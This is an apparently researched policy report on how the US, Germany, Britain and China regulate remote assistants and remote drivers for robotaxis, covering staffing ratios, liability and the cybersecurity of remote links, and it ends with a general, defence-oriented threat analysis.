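In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. A remote agent is neither part of the vehicle nor, in most states, its driver, so it is unclear which level of government should regulate the job. No federal standard covers it. In July 2026 the administration was working on safety requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules could require a car to stop for a school bus without specifying who may advise it remotely.

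The main federal bill on ordinary driverless cars is the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 on 10 February. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law in the end (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Bill Sponsor's tracker page, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action by June.

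Nearly all American rules on remote operators come from states. If Congress overrode those rules without writing its own, remote staff would face fewer requirements than they do now.

The truck bill that would keep remote staff in the United States takes its definitions of remote driver and remote assistance from SAE, according to Rep. Fong's office. It would also exempt fully autonomous trucks from requirements meant for humans, such as drug tests and limits on working hours. The exemption makes sense for software, but the remote staff who advise the trucks can still be tired or drunk. Kevin Mullin's bill would set up a 24-hour hotline between emergency crews and robotaxi companies (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)).

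### California's assistants and remote drivers

California has much more detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026, and some parts took effect later, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* follows SAE in distinguishing remote assistants, who give a car "information or advice", from remote drivers. An assistant may also alert the car that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. A Tesla operator who took direct control of a car in California would be a remote driver and need a state permit.

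| | Remote assistant (section 227.40) | Remote driver (section 227.38) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any valid driving licence | Valid licence held for the past three years |
| Driving record | No rule | At most one violation point; no at-fault injury crash; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| State permit for the individual | Not required | Required |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of driving task |
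| Fatigue | No rule | Company must describe how it reduces fatigue |
| Staffing | Company must explain how it decides how many agents to have available | Company must explain how it assigns remote drivers |

Before this revision, section 227.38 covered driverless testing permits, so older references to that number are about those permits. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to deployed fleets. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must also follow the state Public Utilities Commission's separate rules, which did not change.

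The rules for remote assistants probably changed little at Waymo, because they closely resemble what the company told Markey it already does, including certifying agents for each type of request. They also don't require assistants to work in the United States. The DMV accepts foreign licences, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in June. California has since passed a location rule, but it covers only remote drivers.

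The same paper describes a gap in the rules on driving hours. A taxi driver in California can't drive for more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break, but a remote driver of an ordinary car has no such limit.

California requires a company to describe its remote assistance arrangements in its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough, but sets no staffing ratio or maximum latency. The safety case must include the average and maximum latency between car and assistant, and the tests showing that the operation can cope with them. The DMV can therefore obtain the worst-case figure that Waymo did not give Markey, though a company may ask to keep it confidential. The car also needs a backup communications network, and the company must monitor the link continuously.

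Both remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and keep it there. Someone with situational awareness of the vehicle must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. When officials send a digital order to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet away.

### Florida, Texas and places still deciding

Relying on a 2020 paper, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote in February that only Florida requires remote operators to be in the United States. Florida's 2019 rule applies to a "remote human operator", someone outside the vehicle who engages or monitors it from a distance, and also requires the operator to hold an American driving licence.

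It is not entirely clear whether this covers an agent in Manila who answers a question from a car in Miami. Waymo could argue that its agents neither engage the driving system nor monitor the car. But an agent has to watch live video to answer a question, which is monitoring in the everyday sense. The law is harder to apply because it does not mention advice.

Texas regulates the company more than the individual. A law in force since late May 2026 requires an on-board camera and an authorization from the state DMV, which the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Virginia still had no specific law on autonomous vehicles in late November. A group of its legislators had recommended a pilot programme under the state DMV (All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh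 rules for self-driving cars* (2026)).

The District of Columbia may go furthest in regulating staffing. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November draft that would let the city's taxi regulator set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. The draft would also cap each company at 200 cars. At Waymo's February ratio, 200 cars would need about five agents, but Waymo's agents serve many cities from a shared pool. The regulator would have to decide whether an agent who is also helping cars in Phoenix counts towards Washington's total. Requiring dedicated agents would lose the advantages of the shared pool.

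### Germany's technical supervisor

According to KBA, the federal vehicle authority, Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021 and an ordinance with the details in 2022. The law created the role of technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person who can deactivate a driverless car while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor is not the car's driver and does not have to watch it continuously, so one person can support several cars, and the law sets no ratio of supervisors to cars.

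German law also prescribes how the car and its supervisor work together. If a lorry is blocking the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must put itself into a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre, and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data allow a proper assessment and traffic safety is not at risk. The car must reject any manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor that would endanger people. Germany makes this a condition of approval, while American companies promise this kind of safeguard voluntarily.

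The link must be stable enough for the job and secure against intruders, and the car has to reach a minimal risk condition if the connection drops. The rules set no numerical limit on latency. The 2022 ordinance was stricter about staff, requiring an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. That seems a poor match for the work. An engineer may understand why the car has stopped, but the experiments on remote operators suggest that much of the difficulty is in understanding what is happening on the street.

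Germany has separate rules for remote driving, published in July 2025 (Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*, 2025). They took effect on 1 December 2025 and expire after five years because the government regards them as a trial (CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*). They cover a person who steers a car from a control room, who is legally its driver. For example, a Berlin car-sharing service has remote drivers bring rental cars to customers' doors (heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*). A robotaxi company whose staff sometimes advise and sometimes drive would have to follow both sets of rules.

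### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, but much of it still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi-like services from spring 2026.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". If a company paid people to watch its cars and press a stop button when needed, the cars would not legally be driving themselves. Agents who wait for requests, as Waymo's do, would not cause that problem. California's requirement that assistants be able to stop a car would probably not cause it either, since an assistant can have a stop button without watching the road in order to use it.

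The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles, which one company can hold. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer, is responsible for how the car drives. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must also detect problems and respond to them. The Act leaves requirements for remote staff's qualifications and equipment to later regulations.

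The Act did not create a similar licence for remote driving, although the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended one in February 2023. The Commission noted that British law doesn't expressly require a driver to be in the vehicle. It proposed prohibiting driving by video link without a safety driver aboard, unless the company had special permission. It also proposed prohibiting all remote driving from abroad for the time being, because British police would struggle to prosecute a driver in another country. That concern applies much more to a driver than to someone who only gives advice.

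### When an agent's wrong answer breaks the law

In January 2026, a remote agent's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus illegally in Austin. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an engaged driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, so the police could cite the company, and the agent's licence would not be at risk. The company had no state authorization that could be suspended at the time. It has one now, and the Texas DMV would decide whether one wrong answer justifies suspending it.

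The 2017 law concerns traffic offences, not compensation. If the car had hit a child, a court would have had to apply the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. The family could argue that the agent was careless, which would generally make the agent's employer liable. They could also argue that Waymo should not have designed the car to send agents such questions or to rely on their answers. If the agent worked for an outside vendor, as Waymo's Philippine staff do, Waymo might argue that the vendor was liable instead. The family would reply that Waymo trains the agents and supervises the vendor.

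Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a company with a notice of noncompliance. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thinks the driving was dangerous. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified fine. The DMV can use it as grounds to investigate, and can reduce a company's fleet or limit where and when its cars run. The rules for test permits expressly count the acts of contractors as well as employees, so a company could not avoid responsibility by blaming a vendor.

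The notice fits remote driving badly because it applies to a car in autonomous mode, meaning that the software is performing the driving task. A remotely driven car isn't in that mode, but it isn't in "conventional mode" either, because the definition requires a driver in the driver's seat. The remote driver seems to meet the general definition of a driver, someone in actual physical control of the car. The natural penalty would then be an ordinary ticket, if the officer can identify the remote driver.

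Florida law treats the automated driving system, when engaged, as the vehicle's operator. Formally, then, the software commits any traffic offence, and the provision doesn't name a person or company to pay the fine.

Suppose a remote agent in Germany tells a driverless car that a red light is green. Under German law, the car is supposed to obey traffic rules by itself, and the supervisor's job is to approve manoeuvres. A car that relied on a human to read the signal might therefore not qualify for approval. If it hit someone, its registered keeper would be liable without proof of fault, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, who could be personally liable for carelessness. It is less clear who would be fined for running the light, because the fine is aimed at drivers and the supervisor isn't one.

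In Britain, nobody would be prosecuted as the driver, because answering one question does not count as controlling or monitoring the car. The regulator could instead penalise the developer or the licensed operator, for example with a fine or an order to correct the problem. An injured person would claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the developer and the operator were separate companies, they would probably dispute whether the question or the answer caused the injury.

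The Law Commission proposed that a remote driver should be responsible for careless driving, as they would be in the car, but not for failures beyond their control, such as a lost connection. The company would be responsible for those failures.

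## Remote safety operators and staffing ratios in China

American regulators mostly let companies decide how many people support their driverless cars. China's central government has published a minimum, usually quoted as one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis. These operators monitor driverless cars from a distance and can intervene. The minimum covers fewer cars than the quoted ratio suggests, and a company's actual obligations depend largely on its permit from the city.

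### The one-to-three rule

The ratio comes from the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). CSET, the American research centre that translated the guidelines, had seen no final version by October 2025.

The guidelines require a safety operator on board "conditionally" and "highly" automated taxis. A "fully autonomous" taxi may have a remote operator instead if the city government approves, the taxi stays within a designated area, and there is at least one operator for every three vehicles.

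On China's scale of driving automation, "highly automated" means Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis. Taken literally, the guidelines require a person inside each one. The remote option is only for Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a human can and which no company operates. CSET's introduction to its translation leaves out this distinction and describes an exception for driverless taxis in general.

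Yet robotaxis with no staff on board carry passengers in several Chinese cities, probably because the guidelines cover only vehicles with "product access", the industry ministry's approval for a model. The transport ministry's 2022 consultation draft had no such condition and defined automated vehicles by their capabilities. Robotaxi companies generally work under city permits for testing and "demonstration" services, so the final guidelines probably don't bind them directly.

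In November 2023, four Chinese ministries launched a pilot scheme for approving Level 3 and Level 4 models for product access. Even cars approved under the scheme must have a safety operator in the driver's seat while they are on the road, according to Han Kun Law Offices' commentary (2023).

The 1:3 ratio still matters as a benchmark. Local transport departments may set stricter requirements than the guidelines, and a city that writes 1:3 into its permits makes it binding on the companies there. *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”* (AutocarMax, 2026), an article on a Chinese car blog, describes the ratio simply as current policy and as the industry's main bottleneck.

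### What a remote safety operator does

The most detailed description of the remote safety operator's job is in drafting notes by the China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025), the transport ministry's research institute. The notes accompany a proposed trade-association standard for remote safety operators in demonstration services. The drafters surveyed Baidu, DiDi, Pony.ai and WeRide. An employee of Baidu's robotaxi business drafted the chapter on what operators do during a shift.

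Before a shift, an operator takes an alcohol test and checks the control console, the network and the condition of the cars. If a car reports a fault, the operator requests a different one. During normal driving, the operator watches the cars and the traffic around them. When something goes wrong, the operator reports it and, depending on the severity, takes over the driving, pulls the car over, or works with staff on the ground. At the end of the shift, the operator repeats the checks and may leave only after the operations platform confirms them.

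A remote safety operator in China does a different job from a Waymo agent, who only answers requests. Under Britain's BSI definition, the operator's job would already count as remote driving. Chinese companies often call the driving part "parallel driving". The ministry's guidelines require safety operators to be able to take control in an emergency, but set no maximum speed or delay for remote driving. The institute's notes mention network checks but don't give a delay limit either.

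Three cars per operator is not a cautious ratio if the operator has to drive one of them, because nobody is then watching the other two properly. In the experiment by Kalamkar and colleagues, people missed more alerts about other vehicles while driving one. A control centre could pass the other two cars to a colleague, whom the proposed standard would require to check each car's condition again. But unless the centre keeps spare staff, that colleague would then have five cars.

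The guidelines also require safety operators to know their cars' routes, the traffic rules and the automated driving system, and to hold the professional qualifications for the kind of transport they support. The institute complained in its notes that the industry had no agreed definition of a remote safety operator, and it wanted to help prepare for a single national system of training and assessment. In September 2025, the China Road Traffic Safety Association (2025) issued its own revised standard for training and testing the staff who keep connected vehicles safe. Association standards are normally voluntary and take effect only when a city or company adopts them.

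### How cities let the operator leave the car

Cities usually widen a company's permission in steps. A company first tests with a safety operator on board, then without one, and may later carry paying passengers over a larger area. The ride-hailing company CaoCao reached the second step in Hangzhou on 27 July 2026. *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads in Hangzhou* (Monika, 2026) describes a small trial in one district, where cars accept a ride only when a designated station triggers the request. These restrictions limit how many unfamiliar situations the remote staff must handle at first.

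Shenzhen recently revised its rules for testing and demonstration services, sorting roads into tiers and encouraging fully driverless tests, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). A tiered system could also vary the number of remote staff per car, with more on difficult roads.

Pony.ai's service in Guangzhou grew quickly after the company obtained a demonstration licence in April 2026. It has since joined two separate service areas into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to its third-quarter results, 小马智行's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). A remote operator may now have to follow a car from the city centre to the outlying district of Nansha. The guidelines' requirement to know the route is harder to meet over such an area than on a few fixed streets.

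Shanghai published a draft taxi regulation for comment in October 2026. The text, in 央广网's *上海拟依法推动自动驾驶技术在出租汽车行业的应用* (2026), promotes automated taxis in general terms but sets specific requirements for human drivers. They must have three years' driving experience, pass a professional exam, have no record of dangerous driving and be no older than 63. The basic licensing article lists permits for taxi companies, ride-hailing platforms, drivers and vehicles, but no separate permit for remote safety operators.

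### What the ratio would mean for today's fleets

Chinese robotaxi fleets are now large enough that the ratio of vehicles to remote operators greatly affects how many operators a company needs. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aimed to have 3,500 by year-end. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to Huxiu. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of 500,000 robotaxis in China by 2030.

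The table compares the 1:3 minimum with Waymo's ratio in February 2026, assuming that every car is on the road.

| Fleet | Cars | Operators on duty at 1:3 | Agents on duty at Waymo's 1:43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, September 2026 | 2,768 | 923 | 64 |
| Pony.ai, target for end of 2026 | 3,500 | 1,167 | 81 |
| WeRide, July 2026 | 1,800 | 600 | 42 |
| China, estimate for 2030 | 500,000 | 167,000 | 11,600 |

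These are hypothetical staffing levels, not headcounts. They also overstate what a Chinese rule would require of Pony.ai and WeRide, since both have some cars abroad. The ratio matters to investors because filling the 167,000 posts in the last row around the clock would take about 700,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

When a company gives investors a ratio of cars to remote operators, the figure could be its normal staffing, the maximum its permit allows, or a target. Only the normal staffing ratio shows how many cars each operator is looking after. A company with more than three cars per operator isn't necessarily breaking the national guidelines, because the guidelines probably don't cover its cars. The relevant limit would be in its city permit.

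AutocarMax reproduces an estimate by the brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan that puts daily labour costs at 230 yuan for each of Baidu's fifth-generation cars and 77 yuan for each sixth-generation car. The second figure is almost exactly a third of the first, so the brokerage may have assumed one person per older car and one person per three newer cars. If so, the estimate is derived from the rule and is not evidence of how Baidu staffs its control rooms.

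AutocarMax also reports that safety staff account for 38% of the average cost of an Apollo Go ride, but gives no source. In the brokerage's model, labour is 40% of the daily cost of the older car and 26% of the cost of the newer one, so 38% would fit a fleet of mostly older cars. The figure may also be out of date, because the article gives Apollo Go's total distance in October 2026 as 240 million kilometres, while FintecDaily says Baidu had already reported more than 350 million in its second-quarter results.

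The ratio can't be inferred from profits either. Huxiu reports that Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now cover their own costs, excluding headquarters research and expansion. AutocarMax puts daily revenue in Shenzhen at 338 yuan per car in February. If a Pony.ai car costs as much to run as Baidu's newer model, energy, depreciation and maintenance cost 217 yuan a day, leaving 121 for staff. At three cars per operator, the car makes money if the brokerage's figure covers the whole day, because labour then costs 77 yuan per car. If the figure covers only one of two shifts, labour costs about 153 yuan and the car loses money.

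On the brokerage's figures, Baidu's sixth-generation car loses 6 yuan a day with one operator for every three cars. With ten cars per operator, labour would fall to 23 yuan a day per car, and each car would make a daily profit of 48 yuan. Going from ten cars to 43 would add another 18 yuan. Companies therefore have a strong reason to want the limit raised from three, but a much weaker one to match Waymo's ratio.

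### New rules after the Wuhan stoppage

China froze robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026, when about 100 of Baidu's cars apparently lost contact with the company's central systems. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) links the freeze to this incident and describes a gradual resumption in July, when the driving-software company Momenta received a test licence in Shenzhen. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents de Wuhan* (San Vicente, 2026) also reports that the suspension lasted several months. Pony.ai dates its Guangzhou licence to April, so the freeze either began after that or allowed exceptions.

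Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was investigating the cause of the stoppage and would publish its findings and the corrections it required. Apollo Go partly resumed service in August but avoided the busiest central streets, and some users in the outlying district of Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. Keeping the cars off busy streets limits the harm from another stoppage but doesn't make one less likely.

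The largest national change is a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, which China released on 4 August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the standard applies both to robotaxis and to cars that rely on a human as backup, and that manufacturers must show their systems can drive as safely as humans.

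The public consultation on the standard's 62-page draft was already under way before the Wuhan incident and closed on 13 April, so the standard was not simply a response to it. But one clause deals directly with the problem in Wuhan. According to 数智研究社, the version completed on 16 June requires a car to handle the situation with its own on-board system if its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

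This clause would do more to prevent another incident like the one in Wuhan than a staffing ratio could, assuming the August text kept it. A 1:3 ratio implies about 33 remote operators for 100 cars, but even they could not have taken over cars they had no connection to. Only staff on the ground can help when the link is down, and the national guidelines set no minimum number for them.

### Should the government fix a ratio?

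A fixed ratio has the advantage that an inspector can check it by counting. An inspector in California has to judge a company's explanation of its staffing, which takes expertise and data that the company controls. A minimum also stops companies from competing to employ the fewest people in the early years of a service, when nobody knows how often the cars will need help.

The Chinese guidelines don't specify whether operators have to be on duty to count toward the staffing ratio. Suppose a company with 300 cars employs 100 operators on 40-hour weeks, which is exactly three cars per operator. If it runs around the clock, only about 24 operators are working at any moment, and each has more than 12 cars. To reflect actual staffing, the rule would need to compare operators at their consoles with cars on the road at the same time.

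Whether a limit of three cars per operator is sensible depends on what the operators do. If they only answer requests, the limit is wasteful, since cars that each needed one minute of help an hour would give an operator only three minutes of work. If they have to watch the cars continuously, they can give each of three cars 20 minutes of attention an hour, but each of 20 cars only three minutes. Raising the limit to 20 would therefore change the job from watching to waiting for alerts. A city could reasonably allow that, but it should first check that the cars can detect when they need help.

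The strongest practical argument for assigning few cars to each operator is that requests can surge. If every car in a fleet requests help at once and each answer takes a minute, the last car gets its answer after three minutes with three cars per operator, but after 43 minutes with 43. Employing one operator for every three cars is expensive, but it would limit waits during a power cut like San Francisco's. It would still be too few operators if each car needed half an hour of remote driving.

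A fixed ratio also weakens one incentive to improve the software. An American company whose cars become able to handle roadworks without help can employ fewer agents per car. A Chinese company bound to a 1:3 ratio would get fewer delays and happier passengers from the same improvement, but wouldn't save on operators. Supporters of a higher limit could point to Pony.ai's insurance premiums, which fell by 19% per car at the latest renewal. But those premiums reflect how the cars perform with their current supervision, so they can't show that the cars would be as safe with less.

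China could replace the ratio with a limit on how long cars wait for help. Its guidelines already require companies to send key operating data to local authorities in real time. Cars must also record remote commands and whether a human or the system is in control, and keep data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or system failure. If cars also logged when they requested and received help, a city could require, for example, that companies answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. Inspectors could test response times on an ordinary evening and in a simulated power cut. A company could then employ fewer people if its software was good enough, though it might need more than one person per three cars if its software was poor.

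That limit would not cover cars that fail to detect that they need help. For a new service or a difficult road, it would make sense to also keep the number of cars per operator low, and to raise it only after the company has shown how often its operators catch mistakes that the cars don't detect. Shenzhen's tiered roads would be a good place to try this.

### Chinese fleets in Europe

Chinese companies will have to adapt their remote operations as they expand abroad. Pony.ai began a ride service in Zagreb in April 2026 and in September started carrying invited passengers there with no staff on board. It is also testing in Manchester. Baidu began road tests in London in July with Uber and Freenow and hopes to open to the public in 2027.

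Germany's rules would let Chinese companies have more than three cars per operator. Britain's new law could be harder to fit with Chinese practice, because the constant monitoring the Chinese institute describes could mean that a car isn't legally driving itself. Under the full British system, Baidu or Pony.ai would probably have to make its remote staff in Britain wait for requests, as Waymo's do, even if its staff in China still watched cars throughout the journey.

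## Security of remote links and operations centres

A driverless car must accept messages from its operations centre while driving, so an intruder might try to forge, read or block them. There appear to be no public reports of anyone breaking into a live robotaxi fleet through its remote link. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company has little reason to announce an intrusion that hurt nobody.

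### Where an intruder could get in

The closest thing to a public threat analysis is *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the US Department of Transportation's research centre, the Volpe Center. It describes a hypothetical system for guiding trucks with waypoints sent remotely. The team worked through realistic attacks on the trucks and the control centre and found more than 90 threat scenarios. It proposed 24 protective measures, including securing the operators' workstations and keeping the command channel working under attack. The number of scenarios shows how much a designer has to consider, but because the system was hypothetical, it doesn't measure any company's vulnerability.

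The table sets out the main ways in and what an intruder could gain from each.

| Way in | If the car takes only advice | If the car accepts direct control | Video within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Silence; false advice only if the link's protections fail | A moving car loses its driver; false steering only if the protections fail | One car's live feed, if the encryption fails |
| Company's servers | False advice to many cars, or silence for all of them | Possibly control of many cars | Live feeds and any stored recordings |
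| Operator's account | False advice to the cars assigned to it | Control of one car at a time | Feeds from assigned cars, including the cabin at some companies |
| Insider | Same as a stolen account, but harder to spot | Same as a stolen account, but harder to spot | Same as a stolen account |
| Phone network | Silence across an area | Every remotely driven car there must stop by itself | None, if the encryption holds |

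The servers are the most valuable target because they connect to the whole fleet. If each request takes a minute, an attacker using one agent's stolen account could mislead at most 60 cars an hour, and could not choose which ones. An attacker who controlled the servers might reach every car at once. McNamara writes that Waymo's four separate centres harden its system against attack, which would be true if someone cut the power to one building, but not if all four relied on the same compromised login system.

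Encryption doesn't stop insiders, because they already have valid logins. Their sabotage may also look like an ordinary mistake. If supervisors reviewed a random 5% of agents' answers (an invented figure), an agent who deliberately gave ten wrong answers would have a 60% chance of having none of them reviewed. May Mobility records its agents' screens for whole shifts, which would help investigators afterwards.

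An attacker may be able to strand cars just by blocking their signal, without breaking any encryption. Stopping safely is a sensible response to a lost connection, but it lets anyone who can block the link take cars out of service. The apparent loss of contact in Wuhan shows how disruptive this could be, though nobody has blamed an attacker for it.

### Can someone hijack a car that nobody can drive remotely?

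Aurora's trucks have no remote controls, which Interiano says also protects them from outsiders. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate much the same: "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that his assurance does not rule out tampering with the operators' guidance.

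Leaving out the remote controls is a stronger defence than protecting them with a password, because an attacker can't use a function that doesn't exist. But the truck's own software still steers, so the defence works only if nobody can tamper with that software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), which sets out the US Commerce Department's reasons for its rule on connected vehicles, gives the example of a corrupted update that makes an automated driving system open a door while the car is moving. Aurora's design doesn't protect against that kind of attack, so the company would have to secure its updates separately.

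False advice is the more direct danger, and Zoox's security engineers have tested how well the company's car resists it. *Adversarial Fuzzer for Teleoperation Commands* (Hu, Gupta and de Nicola, 2025) describes how they used fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of altered inputs to find the ones that break it. They began with more than 300 situations, such as a car following a suggested path around a construction truck. Their software then shifted the path or changed the timing of a manoeuvre, simulated the result, and used the car's behaviour to choose the next change.

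More than 50,000 variations produced three collisions that the team counted as valid. The car was pulling out of a parking lane in one, reversing into a junction in another, and turning right among other vehicles in the third. All three occurred in simulation on outdated software, and the engineers also showed an improved version.

Three in 50,000 is a low rate, but it does not measure the chance that malicious advice would cause a crash, because an intruder who found one path that worked could keep using it. Nalevanko's letter says that a Zoox car would not act on guidance that presents a safety risk, but the result shows that at least one earlier version of the software sometimes did.

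The test covered altered paths and stops, which a car can compare with what its sensors detect. False answers to factual questions, like the "No" about the school bus in Austin, are harder for a car to check. Hu and colleagues suggest studying bad advice combined with errors in the car's perception next. That would be more realistic, since cars often ask for help because they are unsure what they are seeing. *Scenario Fuzzer*, a related demonstration by Hu, de Nicola and colleagues, presents the method as a defence against malicious inputs. It is just as useful against honest mistakes, because the car receives the same bad path in both cases.

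A similar check could protect cars that people do drive remotely. Tech Briefs' *The New Safety Net for Human-Assisted AVs* describes work at Purdue and the University of Michigan on a system that detects a remote driver's dangerous manoeuvres and overrides them before a crash. It would also work against a hijacker, as long as nobody could switch it off remotely.

### Incidents and related research

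*A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) describes the best-known attack on a robotaxi service. Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to one dead-end street at the same time. The cars accumulated there, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. This was a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a service with requests, and it needed only ordinary customer accounts and no hacking.

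A prank like this could also tie up remote staff. In the earlier example of 20 agents serving 1,000 cars, 50 extra one-minute requests arriving together would take about 15 minutes to clear. Limiting how many cars the company sends to one street would help, but better encryption wouldn't.

The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a case involving ordinary connected cars, in which security researchers put malicious software on a carmaker's connectivity system. They could then manipulate features including acceleration, read private data, and extract the credential that the car used to log in to the company's internal network. The researchers attacked the chip itself, so the case doesn't show that someone could do this to a fleet remotely. The stolen credential is still a warning for robotaxi companies, because they also have to verify that the cars connecting to their servers are their own.

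Suppliers are another possible weak point. VicOne's *Beyond the Vehicle* reproduces an advertisement on an underground forum for access to a major car-parts supplier. VicOne, which sells automotive security, acknowledges that such access doesn't immediately let anyone take over a fleet, though stolen engineering data could make a later attack easier.

Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September 2026 that hacking is the biggest risk for robotaxis. She described malware that forces cars to stop until someone fixes the problem, but she still expects robotaxis to be safer than human drivers. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which sells software to carmakers, told Hong that AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses much faster. That is plausible, but he has a commercial interest in the subject, and the only robotaxi attack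 in the article is Walz's prank.

### The defences companies report

The companies' letters to Markey describe their defences in general terms. James Owens of Nuro explains that publishing the details could itself create vulnerabilities.

| Company | Link to the car | Agent's login | Limits on a logged-in agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not stated | Not stated | No remote steering, braking or acceleration |
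| May Mobility | Encrypted; both ends prove their identity | Multi-factor | Can only suggest or approve; system blocks expired commands |
| Motional | Encrypted and segmented | "Modern authentication" | Minimum necessary access; no cabin feeds |
| Nuro | Encrypted | "Strong authentication" | Access controls, without details |
| Tesla | Encrypted and authenticated | Multi-factor, with hardware | Assigned cars only; speed and starting limits on direct control |
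| Waymo | Encrypted; both ends prove their identity | Multi-factor, with hardware | Only the tools the agent has certification for |
| Zoox | Encrypted, on a private wireless network | Multi-factor | Only pre-approved people; no access to riders' personal information |

Waymo and May Mobility use mutual authentication, in which the car and the company's system check each other's identity. This makes it harder for a fake operations centre to advise a car, or for a fake car to send agents misleading video. May Mobility also blocks expired commands, which stops an intruder from recording a genuine approval and resending it later, when the road may no longer be clear.

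If an agent is tricked into typing a password on a fake page, a hardware key helps because the thief would also need the physical device to log in. The key doesn't help if malicious software is already on the agent's computer when they log in, which is a good reason for Waymo to allow remote assistance only on computers it manages and monitors.

Nalevanko writes that only authorised Zoox devices can use the company's private wireless network. That restriction reduces the number of people who can try to attack the network. He doesn't say whether it has its own masts, and if it runs over a phone company's equipment, a failure there could still cut off the cars.

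Tesla has the most to protect because its operators can sometimes drive the cars. They can take direct control only when a car is at a standstill, so an intruder could not take over one travelling at full speed. But every car stops at red lights, and Steakley doesn't say whether the automated system would grant access there. The 10 mph limit is a more useful safeguard because a car at that speed has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, though it could still seriously injure someone on a crossing.

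How much these limits help depends on where the software enforces them, which neither letter makes clear. If the car enforces the 10 mph cap, even someone who controls Tesla's servers can't exceed it by sending a faster command, but they might be able to remove the cap if the operations centre enforces it. The same issue applies to Waymo's certification, because an intruder who reached the systems that restrict agents' tools could perhaps give one account every permission.

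### What the standards and the connected-vehicle rule cover

ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard for managing cybersecurity risks in road vehicles. It requires engineers to define a system, identify threats to it, rate the risks, and set out how to reduce them. It does not prescribe technologies such as hardware keys. The standard formally covers the vehicle's electronics, though engineers may also consider outside servers. The Volpe Center showed that the method works for a control centre too. Steakley says Tesla builds and maintains its vehicles under a security framework with ISO 21434 certification, but she does not say that the centres in Austin and Palo Alto are certified.

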